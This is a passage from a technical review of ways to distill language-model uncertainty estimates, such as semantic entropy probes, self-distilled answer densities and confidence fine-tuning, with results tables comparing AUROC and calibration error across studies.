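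Their intuition for the better transfer is that semantic entropy is a property of the source model, so the model's hidden states should encode it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. Training on correctness labels may also lead a probe to learn which topics in a particular dataset the model gets wrong, which would be of little use on another dataset.

Within a single dataset, however, correctness probes do better than semantic entropy probes. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, trained both on the hidden state at the end of the question and averaged the results over seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.771 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.759 for the semantic entropy probe. On questions from MMLU, the figures were 0.679 and 0.628.

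### Predicting the whole distribution of answers

A single number can't show which answers the source model is likely to give. A semantic entropy of 0.80 could mean that the model's answers are split between Canberra and Sydney, or between two dates. Phillips and colleagues therefore trained a student to predict the distribution of the answers' meanings, a method they call Semantic Self-Distillation.

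The training data came from 4,000 questions in each of two datasets, TriviaQA and the MMLU questions that make sense without multiple-choice options. The source model generated 32 sampled answers to each question, or 128,000 per dataset. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector of 128 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had nearby vectors. For most experiments, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, then reduced each vector to 16 numbers.

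The student receives only the source model's hidden state at the last token of the question, from one layer. It is a mixture density network, an ordinary feed-forward network whose outputs are the parameters of a probability density. With h for the hidden state and z for an answer's vector, the density is

q(z | h) = Σ π(k) N(z; μ(k), σ²(k))

Each N is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in the 16-dimensional space. The network computes each distribution's weight π(k), centre μ(k) and width in each dimension σ(k) from h. With ten distributions, it outputs 330 numbers: ten weights, 160 coordinates for the centres and 160 widths. The students had between about 600,000 and 10 million parameters.

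For the question about Australia, a good student would put a large bump where the answers meaning "Canberra" lie, a smaller one at "Sydney" and perhaps a tiny one at "Melbourne". Training pushes it towards this by maximising the average log-density at the sampled answers:

Σ (1/32) Σ log q(z(s) | h)

The outer sum is over the questions, and the inner sum is over the 32 answers to each. A density integrates to 1, so the student can't make it high everywhere and has to concentrate it where the source model's answers tend to fall.

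To get a single score from the density, Phillips and colleagues compute its Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂ = −log ∫ q(z | h)² dz

The integral is large when the density is concentrated and small when it is spread out. The version for separate groups sums the squared shares, which gives the chance that two random answers fall in the same group. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and −log 0.54 is 0.62. The score for a density can be negative, because a narrow peak can be higher than 1, but this doesn't affect how the score ranks questions.

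The ordinary (Shannon) entropy of a mixture of normal distributions generally has no exact formula, so computing it would require more sampling or an approximation. The integral of the square has one:

∫ q² dz = Σ Σ π(i) π(j) N(μ(i); μ(j), σ²(i) + σ²(j))

Both sums run over the bumps. Each term measures how far two of them overlap, so ten bumps require just 100 terms.

The entropy of the student's predicted density can be high because the student is uncertain, even if the source model isn't. Suppose the source model always answers "Sydney" to one question and "Vienna" to another, and the student can't distinguish the two hidden states. The best density it can predict has two equal bumps, one at each city. If the bumps don't overlap, the entropy is higher by log 2 (about 0.69) than if the student could tell the questions apart. A semantic entropy probe wouldn't have this problem, since its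 target would be "low" for both questions. The density's entropy therefore partly measures how hard the answer is to predict from the question. This might help to predict errors, if answers that are hard to predict are also more often wrong.

### How well the student does

Phillips and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new questions from each dataset. The task was to predict whether the source model's low-temperature answer was wrong. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven source models. "Teacher dispersion" is the standard deviation of the 32 answer vectors, which the student tries to match without sampling.

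| Method | Learns from | Samples at use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | nothing | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | correctness labels | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | high or low semantic entropy | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | vectors of 32 answers | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Teacher dispersion | nothing | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |

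On TriviaQA, the student scored slightly higher than its teacher. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to the student smoothing out the teacher's sampling noise. But the teacher in the table uses only 16 numbers per answer, which discards much of its information. With all 128, the teacher's AUROC rose to 0.757, while the student's stayed at about 0.70.

The student's score also somewhat overstates how well a typical student performs. Phillips and colleagues report the best of many network sizes for each source model, apparently chosen using the same AUROC values they report as results. Averaged over all the sizes they tried, students with ten bumps scored 0.666 and those with one bump 0.648. A typical student with 16-dimensional targets therefore scored below even the reduced teacher's 0.699.

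Making the network larger barely helped. Phillips and colleagues conclude that performance is limited by how much information about the spread one hidden state contains. For three source models, they also tried giving the network hidden states from several layers. This raised the average AUROC by up to 0.018 for two of the models and lowered it for the third, Qwen3 4B, perhaps because 4,000 questions were too few for the larger input.

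They recommend checking how closely a student's entropy follows the teacher's dispersion before using it. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over several network sizes, was 0.60 for Ministral 8B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Across source models and network sizes, students that followed the teacher more closely usually predicted errors better. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average correlation was only 0.42, yet the best student had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.666 for the teacher. That student must have learned something about errors that the teacher's dispersion doesn't measure.

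### Why correctness labels still give a better score

The correctness probe learns the quantity that the test measures, whereas the other students learn the spread of answers, which is only correlated with error. The answer vectors can be spread out even when every answer is right, because a question has several right answers or the source model adds different details to the same one. Correctness labels also let a probe learn which kinds of question the source model gets wrong in the same way every time.

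On TriviaQA, this can't be the whole explanation, because semantic entropy itself scored higher than the correctness probe, 0.804 to 0.771. A probe that reproduced semantic entropy perfectly would have scored higher too, but the semantic entropy probe scored lower because it recovers only part of the signal. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) attributes the effectiveness of semantic entropy to the extra tokens the source model spends exploring possible answers. If that is right, some of the information may not exist in the hidden state until the model has generated those tokens.

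On MMLU, the correctness probe also outscored semantic entropy, 0.679 to 0.663, so even a network that reproduced semantic entropy perfectly would have scored lower than the probe. Phillips and colleagues had expected this because MMLU contains more reasoning questions, and earlier work had found the spread of answers less informative for such questions.

For long answers, a probe may not need training targets computed from multiple sampled answers. Han, Band and colleagues report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that a simple probe on the hidden states of a single generated text performed about as well as compute-intensive methods that sample many texts.

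### What a density can do that one number can't

The student's density can also score a particular answer. The program embeds the answer as z and computes log q(z | h), which is high if the source model often gives answers with that meaning. For the question about Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney" should both score well and "photosynthesis" should score badly.

Phillips and colleagues tested this by pairing each question either with the source model's own answer or with an answer to a different question. The density distinguished the two kinds of pairs with an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.989, depending on the source model and dataset. This could help catch a corrupted cache or an irrelevant retrieved document, but the task is easy because a random answer usually has nothing to do with the question.

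The likelihood was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.557 and 0.616 on TriviaQA and between 0.519 and 0.576 on MMLU. A plausible wrong answer such as "Sydney" is close in meaning to the right one, and the source model may give it often. Phillips and colleagues advise against using the likelihood alone to detect errors.

The density did contain some finer detail. Picking the option to which the student assigned the highest density gave the correct answer on 29% to 36% of MMLU questions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The source models answered 36% to 55% of the same questions correctly without seeing the options. For now, the density is mainly useful for checking whether an answer fits the question.

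### Teaching the source model to state its own confidence

Semantic entropy is calculated without reference to the correct answer, so it doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct at a given spread. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability by labeling the sampled answers for correctness. They train the source model itself, rather than a separate estimator, to state a confidence in words along with its answer.

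For each of 20,000 training questions, the source model writes 100 answers. Hager and colleagues remove differences in punctuation and capitalisation and count how often each answer appears. They then use the correctness labels to fit an isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The curve converts an answer's frequency into the observed chance that an answer with that frequency is right.

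Suppose the source model answers "Canberra" 70 times, "Sydney" 26 times and "Melbourne" 4 times. If answers that appear about 70% of the time are right in 55% of cases, "Canberra" gets a confidence of 0.55. If answers that appear about 26% of the time are right in 15% of cases, "Sydney" gets 0.15. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bins, from "very low" to "very high", and writes two training examples: "Canberra (with medium confidence)" and "Sydney (with very low confidence)". Fine-tuning on such examples teaches the source model to add the confidence phrase to its own answers. Unlike semantic entropy, this training target depends on the answer as well as the question.

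The wrong answers among the examples may help the model learn when to state low confidence, but they also train it to write wrong answers. Hager and colleagues always include the right answers and tune the number of wrong ones.

They tested the method on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of semantic clustering, their version of Farquhar and colleagues' method, which uses 20 samples per test question. The last two columns give accuracy after fine-tuning and accuracy when the original model was asked for an answer and a confidence.

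| Source model and dataset | Uncertainty Distillation | Semantic clustering | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 0.532 | 0.613 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.653 | 0.685 |

The fine-tuned models ranked their answers better in all four tests, without sampling. However, they used labels, which semantic clustering doesn't. They also gave more wrong answers than the prompted models, and the AUROC values come from different sets of answers, so some of the improvement might be due to new mistakes that are easy to detect. In an early experiment with T5-base, a small model from 2019, Hager and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.771 for calibrated token probabilities,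 but an accuracy of 0.711 compared with 0.811, which is a large loss for a better confidence score.

For that experiment, they plotted the share of correct answers for each confidence phrase instead of reporting ECE, because phrases such as "high confidence" don't correspond to exact numbers. The share of correct answers generally rose with the stated confidence.

### The cost of training and the cost of use

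The table compares what each method costs in training and in use.

| Method | Answers per training question | Other training costs | Extra cost per user question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | none | none | 5 to 20 answers, then grouping |
| Correctness probe | 1 | a correctness label | almost none |
| Semantic entropy probe | about 10 | grouping the answers | almost none |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 32 | embedding the answers | almost none |
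| Uncertainty Distillation | 100 | correctness labels, fine-tuning the source model | a few more tokens |

Phillips and colleagues estimate the computation needed to sample S answers as S times the combined length of the question and answer, plus the computation for grouping them. For a 50-token question and a 20-token answer, ten samples require processing 700 tokens, compared with 70 for one. A server that processes the question once and reuses the result would process only 250. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. A probe at the end of the question adds almost no computation, because the source model has to process the question anyway.

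Semantic Self-Distillation needs 128,000 sampled answers for one dataset, as many as sampling ten answers to each of 12,800 user questions. A busy service would soon save that much sampling. Uncertainty Distillation needs 2 million answers, as many as sampling 20 for each of 100,000 user questions, and it also requires fine-tuning. Phillips and colleagues point out that developers often already generate many answers per prompt when they train models by reinforcement learning, and could reuse those.

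They say an advantage of their method over semantic entropy probes is that it doesn't need an inference model to group the sampled answers. But they chose which layer's hidden state to use by training probes on semantic entropy, so their procedure still required that grouping.

The correctness probe takes the least work to train when reference answers exist, because it needs only one answer and one label per question. Learning from the spread of sampled answers makes most sense when labels are expensive.

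### A wrong answer repeated every time

If the source model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" 98% of the time, the chance that ten samples are all "Sydney" is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. With 32 samples, it is still 52%. When all the samples agree, the semantic entropy is 0, as it was for many of the hallucinations in Pawar and colleagues' tests. Taking more samples can only give a more precise estimate of how consistently the model gives the wrong answer.

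OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford group behind the method, cautions that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect these errors to share one mechanism. Semantic entropy detects answers that the model makes up anew each time it is asked, which are a different kind of error from misconceptions absorbed from the training data.

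The student may catch a few of these errors because it doesn't reproduce the spread of sampled answers exactly. If the hidden state for the question about Australia resembles those for questions on which the source model's answers vary, the student will predict some spread for it too. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why their student sometimes beat its teacher. They don't report separate results for the questions on which all 32 answers agreed, which would test the idea directly.

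The labels in Uncertainty Distillation don't solve the problem either, because they only affect the curve that maps frequency to confidence. Suppose that 90% of the answers that appear in all 100 samples are right. The method then assigns 0.9 to every such answer, including the wrong ones, and trains the model to state "very high confidence" with each one. That confidence is correct on average, but it doesn't distinguish "Sydney" from the right answers. A correctness probe has a better chance of doing so, since its training labels mark repeated mistakes as wrong and it can learn which hidden states accompany them.

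## Passing on a teacher's confidence through probes and token probabilities

The teachers in the previous section had to sample many answers to each training question. A teacher can also supply a signal from a single run, using either its token probabilities or the output of a probe on its hidden states. Unlike a typical token distribution, a probe trained on correctness labels already estimates the probability that an answer is right.

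### Matching token distributions

In the classical form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to give every token the same probability as the teacher. Both models compute their probabilities with a softmax that includes a temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one makes them more even. In the table, the teacher has the invented logits from the start of this report, and the student still gives Canberra and Sydney similar probabilities.

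| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.705 | 0.547 | 3 | 0.422 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.260 | 0.331 | 3 | 0.422 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.035 | 0.122 | 1 | 0.155 |

With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is

L = T² Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here it is 0.031, and multiplying by T² gives a loss of about 0.12. Training would raise the student's logit for Canberra relative to the other two. The higher temperature gives more weight to the teacher's preferences among unlikely tokens such as Melbourne. These preferences barely affect the loss at T = 1. The higher temperature also shrinks the gradients, and the factor T² compensates for this when the student also trains on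 the correct token.

This loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so if the teacher wrongly gives "Sydney" a high probability as Australia's capital, the student learns to do the same. The student also copies probabilities that partly reflect wording, such as the chance that an answer starts with "The".

The exception is a task where the whole answer is one choice from a fixed list, such as yes or no. The probability of the choice is then the probability of the answer, and we can compare it with how often the answer is right. Both studies of copied confidence below use such tasks, and in both the student answers the questions itself, so its confidence applies to its own answers, not the teacher's.

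### Whether confidence survives the copying

Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, tested this on BERT, an older text encoder, which they used to classify texts. The teacher had 12 layers and 109 million parameters. The students were two versions of TinyBERT, one with six layers and 67 million parameters and one with four layers and 14.5 million. At the output layer, they learned to minimise the squared difference between their logits and the teacher's, which is another way of matching the distributions.

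For each text on which the teacher and student chose the same class, Vengertsev and Sherman subtracted the teacher's confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen class, from the student's. They counted confidence as preserved if the root mean square of these differences was at most 0.05 on the training data. Comparing the models text by text matters because two models can have similar expected calibration error (ECE) and still differ in their confidence in individual texts. On the training data for MRPC, a paraphrase task, the teacher had an ECE of 0.024 and the six-layer student 0.020, but their confidences in the same text typically differed by 0.066.

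| Task | Six layers, training data | Six layers, new data | Four layers, training data | Four layers, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| QNLI (inference) | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.129 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
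| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.075 |

The six-layer student met the criterion on three of the six tasks and the four-layer student on none. On new data, only the six-layer student for SST-2 would have met it. Vengertsev and Sherman then adjusted training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. On the three tasks the six-layer student had failed, this brought its differences to 0.05 or below on the training data, but they were still between 0.060 and 0.093 on new data.

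A student can also be better calibrated than its teacher without copying the teacher's confidence closely. On new RTE texts, the four-layer student's confidences were far from the teacher's, but its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the teacher. The measure of closeness to the teacher also excludes texts on which the two models disagree, which are the cases where the student's confidence has changed most.

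This method trains all the weights of a small student model. Training requires the teacher's logits and, for TinyBERT, the teacher's hidden states and attention patterns too. After training, only the student runs.

### Correcting the teacher's probabilities before copying them

If the teacher is overconfident, one can correct its probabilities before training the student on them. *FIRST* (Shum, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this for text-generating language models, with teachers of 13 or 33 billion parameters and students of 7 billion. Fine-tuning each teacher on the training task made it overconfident in its most probable token, because fine-tuning pushes the probability of the token in the training text toward 1 and the probability of every other token toward 0.

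Storing a full distribution over 50,000 tokens for every position in a training set would take far too much space. Shum and colleagues found that the five most probable tokens hold over 95% of the probability on average, so they stored only those, which is one ten-thousandth of the values. They then recalibrated the five probabilities:

P′(i) = exp(P(i)/c) / Σ exp(P(j)/c)

Shum and colleagues chose the constant c to give the lowest ECE on validation questions. They call this temperature scaling, but the usual method divides logits by the temperature, whereas their formula divides probabilities. If the teacher's five probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the top token's probability drops to 0.82 with c = 0.3, the value they give as an example. With c = 1, which would change nothing in ordinary temperature scaling, it drops to 0.37.

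With c = 0.3, the formula also prevents any token from getting more than 0.875, even if the teacher was certain of it. That ceiling may suit a hard multiple-choice question, but it is too low for the last fragment of a familiar name, which is almost certain. Shum and colleagues measured calibration only on single-token answers, so their results don't show how the ceiling affects longer text.

The student is trained to match the corrected probabilities by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table gives ECE for two settings. In the first, training and testing both use CommonsenseQA. In the second, training uses Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and testing uses OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

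| Models and test | Teacher | Student fine-tuned on text | Student copying raw probabilities | Student copying corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, CommonsenseQA | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| Llama 2, CommonsenseQA | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| OpenLlama, CommonsenseQA | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| Llama 1, OpenBookQA | 0.202 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.071 |
| Llama 2, OpenBookQA | 0.287 | 0.301 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
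| OpenLlama, OpenBookQA | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.082 |

The student that copied corrected probabilities had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and tied for the lowest in the other. It was also more accurate than the fine-tuned student in all 12. Shum and colleagues also tried moving a fixed amount of probability from the top token to the other four, but this was much less reliable. For Llama 1 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, it raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.190.

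Shum and colleagues argue that a student that copies its teacher's raw probabilities inherits the teacher's poor calibration. Their results support this only in part, since the student had a lower ECE than its teacher in 11 of the 12 tests. As with BERT, the student didn't reproduce its teacher's confidence exactly, but here the difference was usually an improvement.

ECE alone can make a weak model look good, since a model can score well by giving every answer the same confidence. The best OpenLlama student had an ECE of 0.029 on CommonsenseQA after training on Alpaca, but it answered 30.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Shum and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the students' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

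The "small" student model still has 7 billion parameters, all of which need training. Training uses only five probabilities per token from the teacher. Afterwards, the probability the student assigns to its own answer serves as the confidence estimate. The models date from 2023 and picked an option without reasoning first, so the gains may not carry over to current reasoning models.

### Predicting a later probe from an earlier hidden state

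A source model's hidden states contain more information about an answer after the model has written it, but waiting for the answer takes time and computation. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trains a probe that runs before the answer is written to predict the output of a probe that runs afterward.

For each question, the source model first gets a prompt asking how likely it is to succeed, with an instruction not to solve the problem. It then answers the question, and a further prompt asks how likely the answer is to be right. Kale records the hidden state at the last token of both confidence prompts, at every eighth layer, and reduces each vector to 128 numbers with principal component analysis. Training then has two stages:

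- The teacher is a logistic regression on the hidden state after the answer. It learns from correctness labels and outputs a probability t.
- The student is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, on the hidden state before the answer. It learns to minimise (ĉ − t)², where ĉ is its own output.

In principle, the student should learn the same estimates as a probe trained directly on the labels, because an ideal teacher's average output over cases with the same earlier state is the share of those cases in which the answer is right. Any advantage of distillation must therefore arise when data is limited, because a target of 0.7 is less noisy than a mixture of 0s and 1s.

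Kale tested five open models, namely Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and three sizes of Qwen3. The nine datasets cover factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA), logic (RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA) and mathematics (GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH). The main experiment used 1,800 examples, 60% of them for training. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Subject | Before the answer, trained on labels | Before the answer, distilled | After the answer (teacher) |
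|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, distillation closed 58% of the gap to the teacher on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps from averaging the percentages for individual models instead. On factual questions, distillation reduced the ECE from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the teacher.

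The comparison changes two things at once, because the probe trained on labels is a logistic regression and the distilled one a ridge regression. In a smaller experiment, with 600 training examples per subject, Kale tried both kinds of regression with both targets and measured the ECE:

| Target | Regression | Factual questions | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness labels | Logistic | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
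| Correctness labels | Ridge | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| Teacher's output | Logistic | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.297 |
| Teacher's output | Ridge | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |

The teacher's output is a much better target than the labels when both probes are ridge regressions, but with two logistic probes it is worse on factual questions and mathematics and nearly equal on logic. The software may partly explain this difference. Standard logistic regression in scikit-learn, the library Kale used, accepts only class labels, so Kale may have had to round the teacher's output to 0 or 1. If so, the rounding removed the detail that makes the target useful.

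The size of the calibration errors is a bigger concern. Kale chose the examples so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of the total. With that balance, a constant confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of at most 0.15. The best distilled probes for logic and mathematics do worse than that, and so does the teacher, with 0.153 and 0.224. They rank answers better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but their outputs would need recalibration before being used as probabilities.

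Kale also describes the method as sample-efficient. With 25 training examples, the distilled probe had an average ECE of 0.265, compared with 0.303 for a probe trained on 25 labels. But the distilled probe's teacher had learned from the full training split, so the method still needed about a thousand labels. A probe trained directly on 500 labels did better, with an ECE of 0.225.

In Kale's tests on a new dataset from the same subject, the distilled probe had an average ECE of 0.273 after 500 training examples, compared with 0.306 for the probe trained on labels. When the probes were trained on one subject and tested on another, such as factual questions and then mathematics, both had ECEs between about 0.55 and 0.63, and neither was consistently better.

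Both probes are tiny, and the source model doesn't change. The student needs the source model's hidden states when it runs, which rules out most commercial models. It doesn't need the model to answer first, which Kale estimates would take 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. The student can therefore help a program decide whether to look something up before answering, but it can't compare different answers.

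### Turning a probe's score into stated confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use a probe's score to retrain the source model, which then states its confidence in its own text, so hidden states are not needed when the model is used. They asked two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, to reason about the question and their confidence, then give an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100.

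The teacher is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning is finished. The hidden state comes from layer 24 in both models, out of 40 layers in Qwen3 and 34 in Ministral. Xi and colleagues trained the teacher on the models' answers to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with a larger Qwen3 model marking each answer right or wrong.

The student's training text came from 20 sampled responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe scored each response, and a program replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score. For instance, when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B answered York with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66, both in the final line and where the reasoning mentioned the number. It left the wrong answer and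 the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

This can leave a response that contains the words "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35, so Xi and colleagues had another language model rate how well the wording fitted the new number. They kept at most one response per question, and only if it had the top rating. They then fine-tuned the base versions of the models, which had no reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by two or three percentage points, whether or not they had changed the confidence numbers.

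A variant replaces each response's score with the average probe score over all 20 responses to the question. The table compares both versions with other sources of confidence. "Other datasets" is the average over EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which Xi and colleagues did not use to train the students. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Source of confidence | Qwen3, TriviaQA | Qwen3, other datasets | Ministral, TriviaQA | Ministral, other datasets |
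|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.825 / 0.178 | 0.715 / 0.542 | 0.669 / 0.247 | 0.636 / 0.634 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.636 / 0.251 | 0.586 / 0.695 | 0.569 / 0.302 | 0.520 / 0.753 |
| Classifier on surface features | 0.858 / 0.042 | 0.697 / 0.332 | 0.770 / 0.042 | 0.673 / 0.329 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.948 / 0.014 | 0.795 / 0.062 | 0.915 / 0.019 | 0.774 / 0.100 |
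| Student, share of correct samples as target | 0.878 / 0.093 | 0.747 / 0.227 | 0.826 / 0.123 | 0.734 / 0.251 |
| Student, probe score as target | 0.928 / 0.024 | 0.783 / 0.113 | 0.887 / 0.029 | 0.783 / 0.140 |
| Student, average probe score as target | 0.930 / 0.012 | 0.785 / 0.099 | 0.894 / 0.031 | 0.789 / 0.089 |

Most of the probe's advantage carried over to the students' stated confidence. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on the same kind of responses without changing the confidence numbers, the ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.522, so the improvement comes from the new numbers.

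Token probabilities were poorly calibrated. Qwen3 answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and an ECE of 0.251 implies that its answer tokens had an average probability of about 0.98 if it was overconfident throughout. Such high probabilities would be expected if the reasoning had already determined the answer. The classifier on surface features uses only token probability, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations and the original stated confidence. It worked well on TriviaQA, where Xi and colleagues trained it, but its ECE on the other datasets was about three times that of the students. However, they didn't test a network that, like LARS, matches each probability to its word.

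### A less accurate target that trains a better student

Kadavath and colleagues used the share of correct samples as the training target for P(IK). Xi and colleagues compared this target and the average probe score with Qwen3's success rate on held-out samples. With ten samples per question, the share of correct samples was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.077 compared with 0.187 for the average probe score, but training on the probe score produced a better student.

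To find out why, they built two hybrid targets for Qwen3. One ranked the responses by probe score but took its values from the sampled shares, and its student had an ECE of 0.145 on the other datasets. The reverse combination gave 0.233, no better than the sampled shares alone. So most of the benefit came from how the probe ranks the training responses.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn this ranking because the probe computes it from the model's own hidden state. Sampled accuracy also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't encode, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question. The training loss may make this worse. If half the targets for similar questions are 0 and half are 100, a model trained with squared error would predict 50, but a language model trained to write the number learns to write 0 half the time and 100 the other half.

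Training directly on correctness labels is still competitive. ConfTuner, which trains the final score this way, reached an AUROC of 0.815 and an ECE of 0.125 on the other datasets with Qwen3, so it ranked answers better than either student but was slightly less well calibrated. But when its reasoning also stated a confidence, the final score differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of responses, compared with 0.1% for the student trained on probe scores. Xi and colleagues ran ConfTuner only once, so the small differences may not be reliable.

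### Beyond short factual answers

The results averaged over the other datasets vary widely. With the average probe score as the training target, Qwen3's ECE was 0.077 on EntityQuestions and 0.111 on SimpleQA, where it answered only 8% of the questions correctly and the AUROC was 0.673. On MATH-500, the probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched accuracy.

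Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then tested the student on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The student trained on probe scores had an ECE of 0.058 and an AUROC of 0.843. The corresponding figures were 0.127 and 0.697 for the original model's stated confidence, and 0.130 and 0.773 for the student trained on sampled shares.

The probe mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among several answers to the same question, it ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3, about the same as ranking them by how often each appeared. This explains why averaging the scores over a question did no harm.

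The probe is small, with 5,120 weights for Qwen3, but the student is a full language model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuning changes all of them. Building the training data requires hidden states. Once trained, the student includes its confidence in the text of its answer, so the model's owner could offer this feature through a text-only interface. Someone who only has access to another company's model can't add the feature themselves.

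The student also inherits the probe's failure to detect repeated errors. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3 picked the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, the probe's score averaged 0.67, and all other sources of confidence, including the students, averaged at least 0.65.

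## The assumptions of distillation, and whether the estimator measures the source model's knowledge

A distilled estimator is two steps removed from what the source model has stored about a question. The teacher turns that knowledge state into a number, and the student predicts the number from the inputs it receives. The student's confidence measures the source model's knowledge only if four assumptions hold:

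- The teacher's signal tracks what the source model knows.
- The student's inputs contain enough information to predict the signal.
- The teacher's errors are small enough for the intended use.
- The source model doesn't change after the student's training.

### Testing the assumptions

Nobody can directly observe what a model knows, so researchers usually check whether the signal predicts correct answers. It does so better for some questions than for others. Semantic entropy, for instance, predicted errors much better on TriviaQA than on MMLU. A correct answer is also an imperfect sign of knowledge, since a model can guess right.

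Whether the inputs are good enough depends on how much of the signal they can explain. Write T for the teacher's number and m(x) for its average over all cases with the same input x. The variance of the signal then has two parts:

Var(T) = Var(m(x)) + E[Var(T | x)]

The student can reproduce only the variation in the teacher's numbers that the inputs account for. If those numbers have a variance of 0.09 and the inputs account for a third of it, the remaining variance is 0.06, and even an ideal student would typically miss the teacher's number by √0.06, or about 0.24.

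A student may fit the teacher's signal closely without having any information about the source model's internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B had to predict labels computed from its own hidden states. A simple classifier predicted these labels at least as well as the model did, using only the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words before any layer processes them). A teacher's signal could likewise come from hidden states and still depend mostly on the topic of the question.

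The source model changes whenever its provider updates it. Suppose an estimator has learned that a model gets 55% of questions about capital cities right, and an update raises this to 90%. If the estimator receives only the question, it will still output 0.55, which is now 0.35 too low. If it also receives the answer, it may do better, because it can favour answers that look right, whichever model produced them. A probe may fail completely, since retraining can change what a given direction in the hidden states encodes. An approximate test is to apply an estimator to a source model that was not in its training data. HALT lost most of its advantage over guessing in this test, while LARS lost little.

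### How teacher and student errors add up

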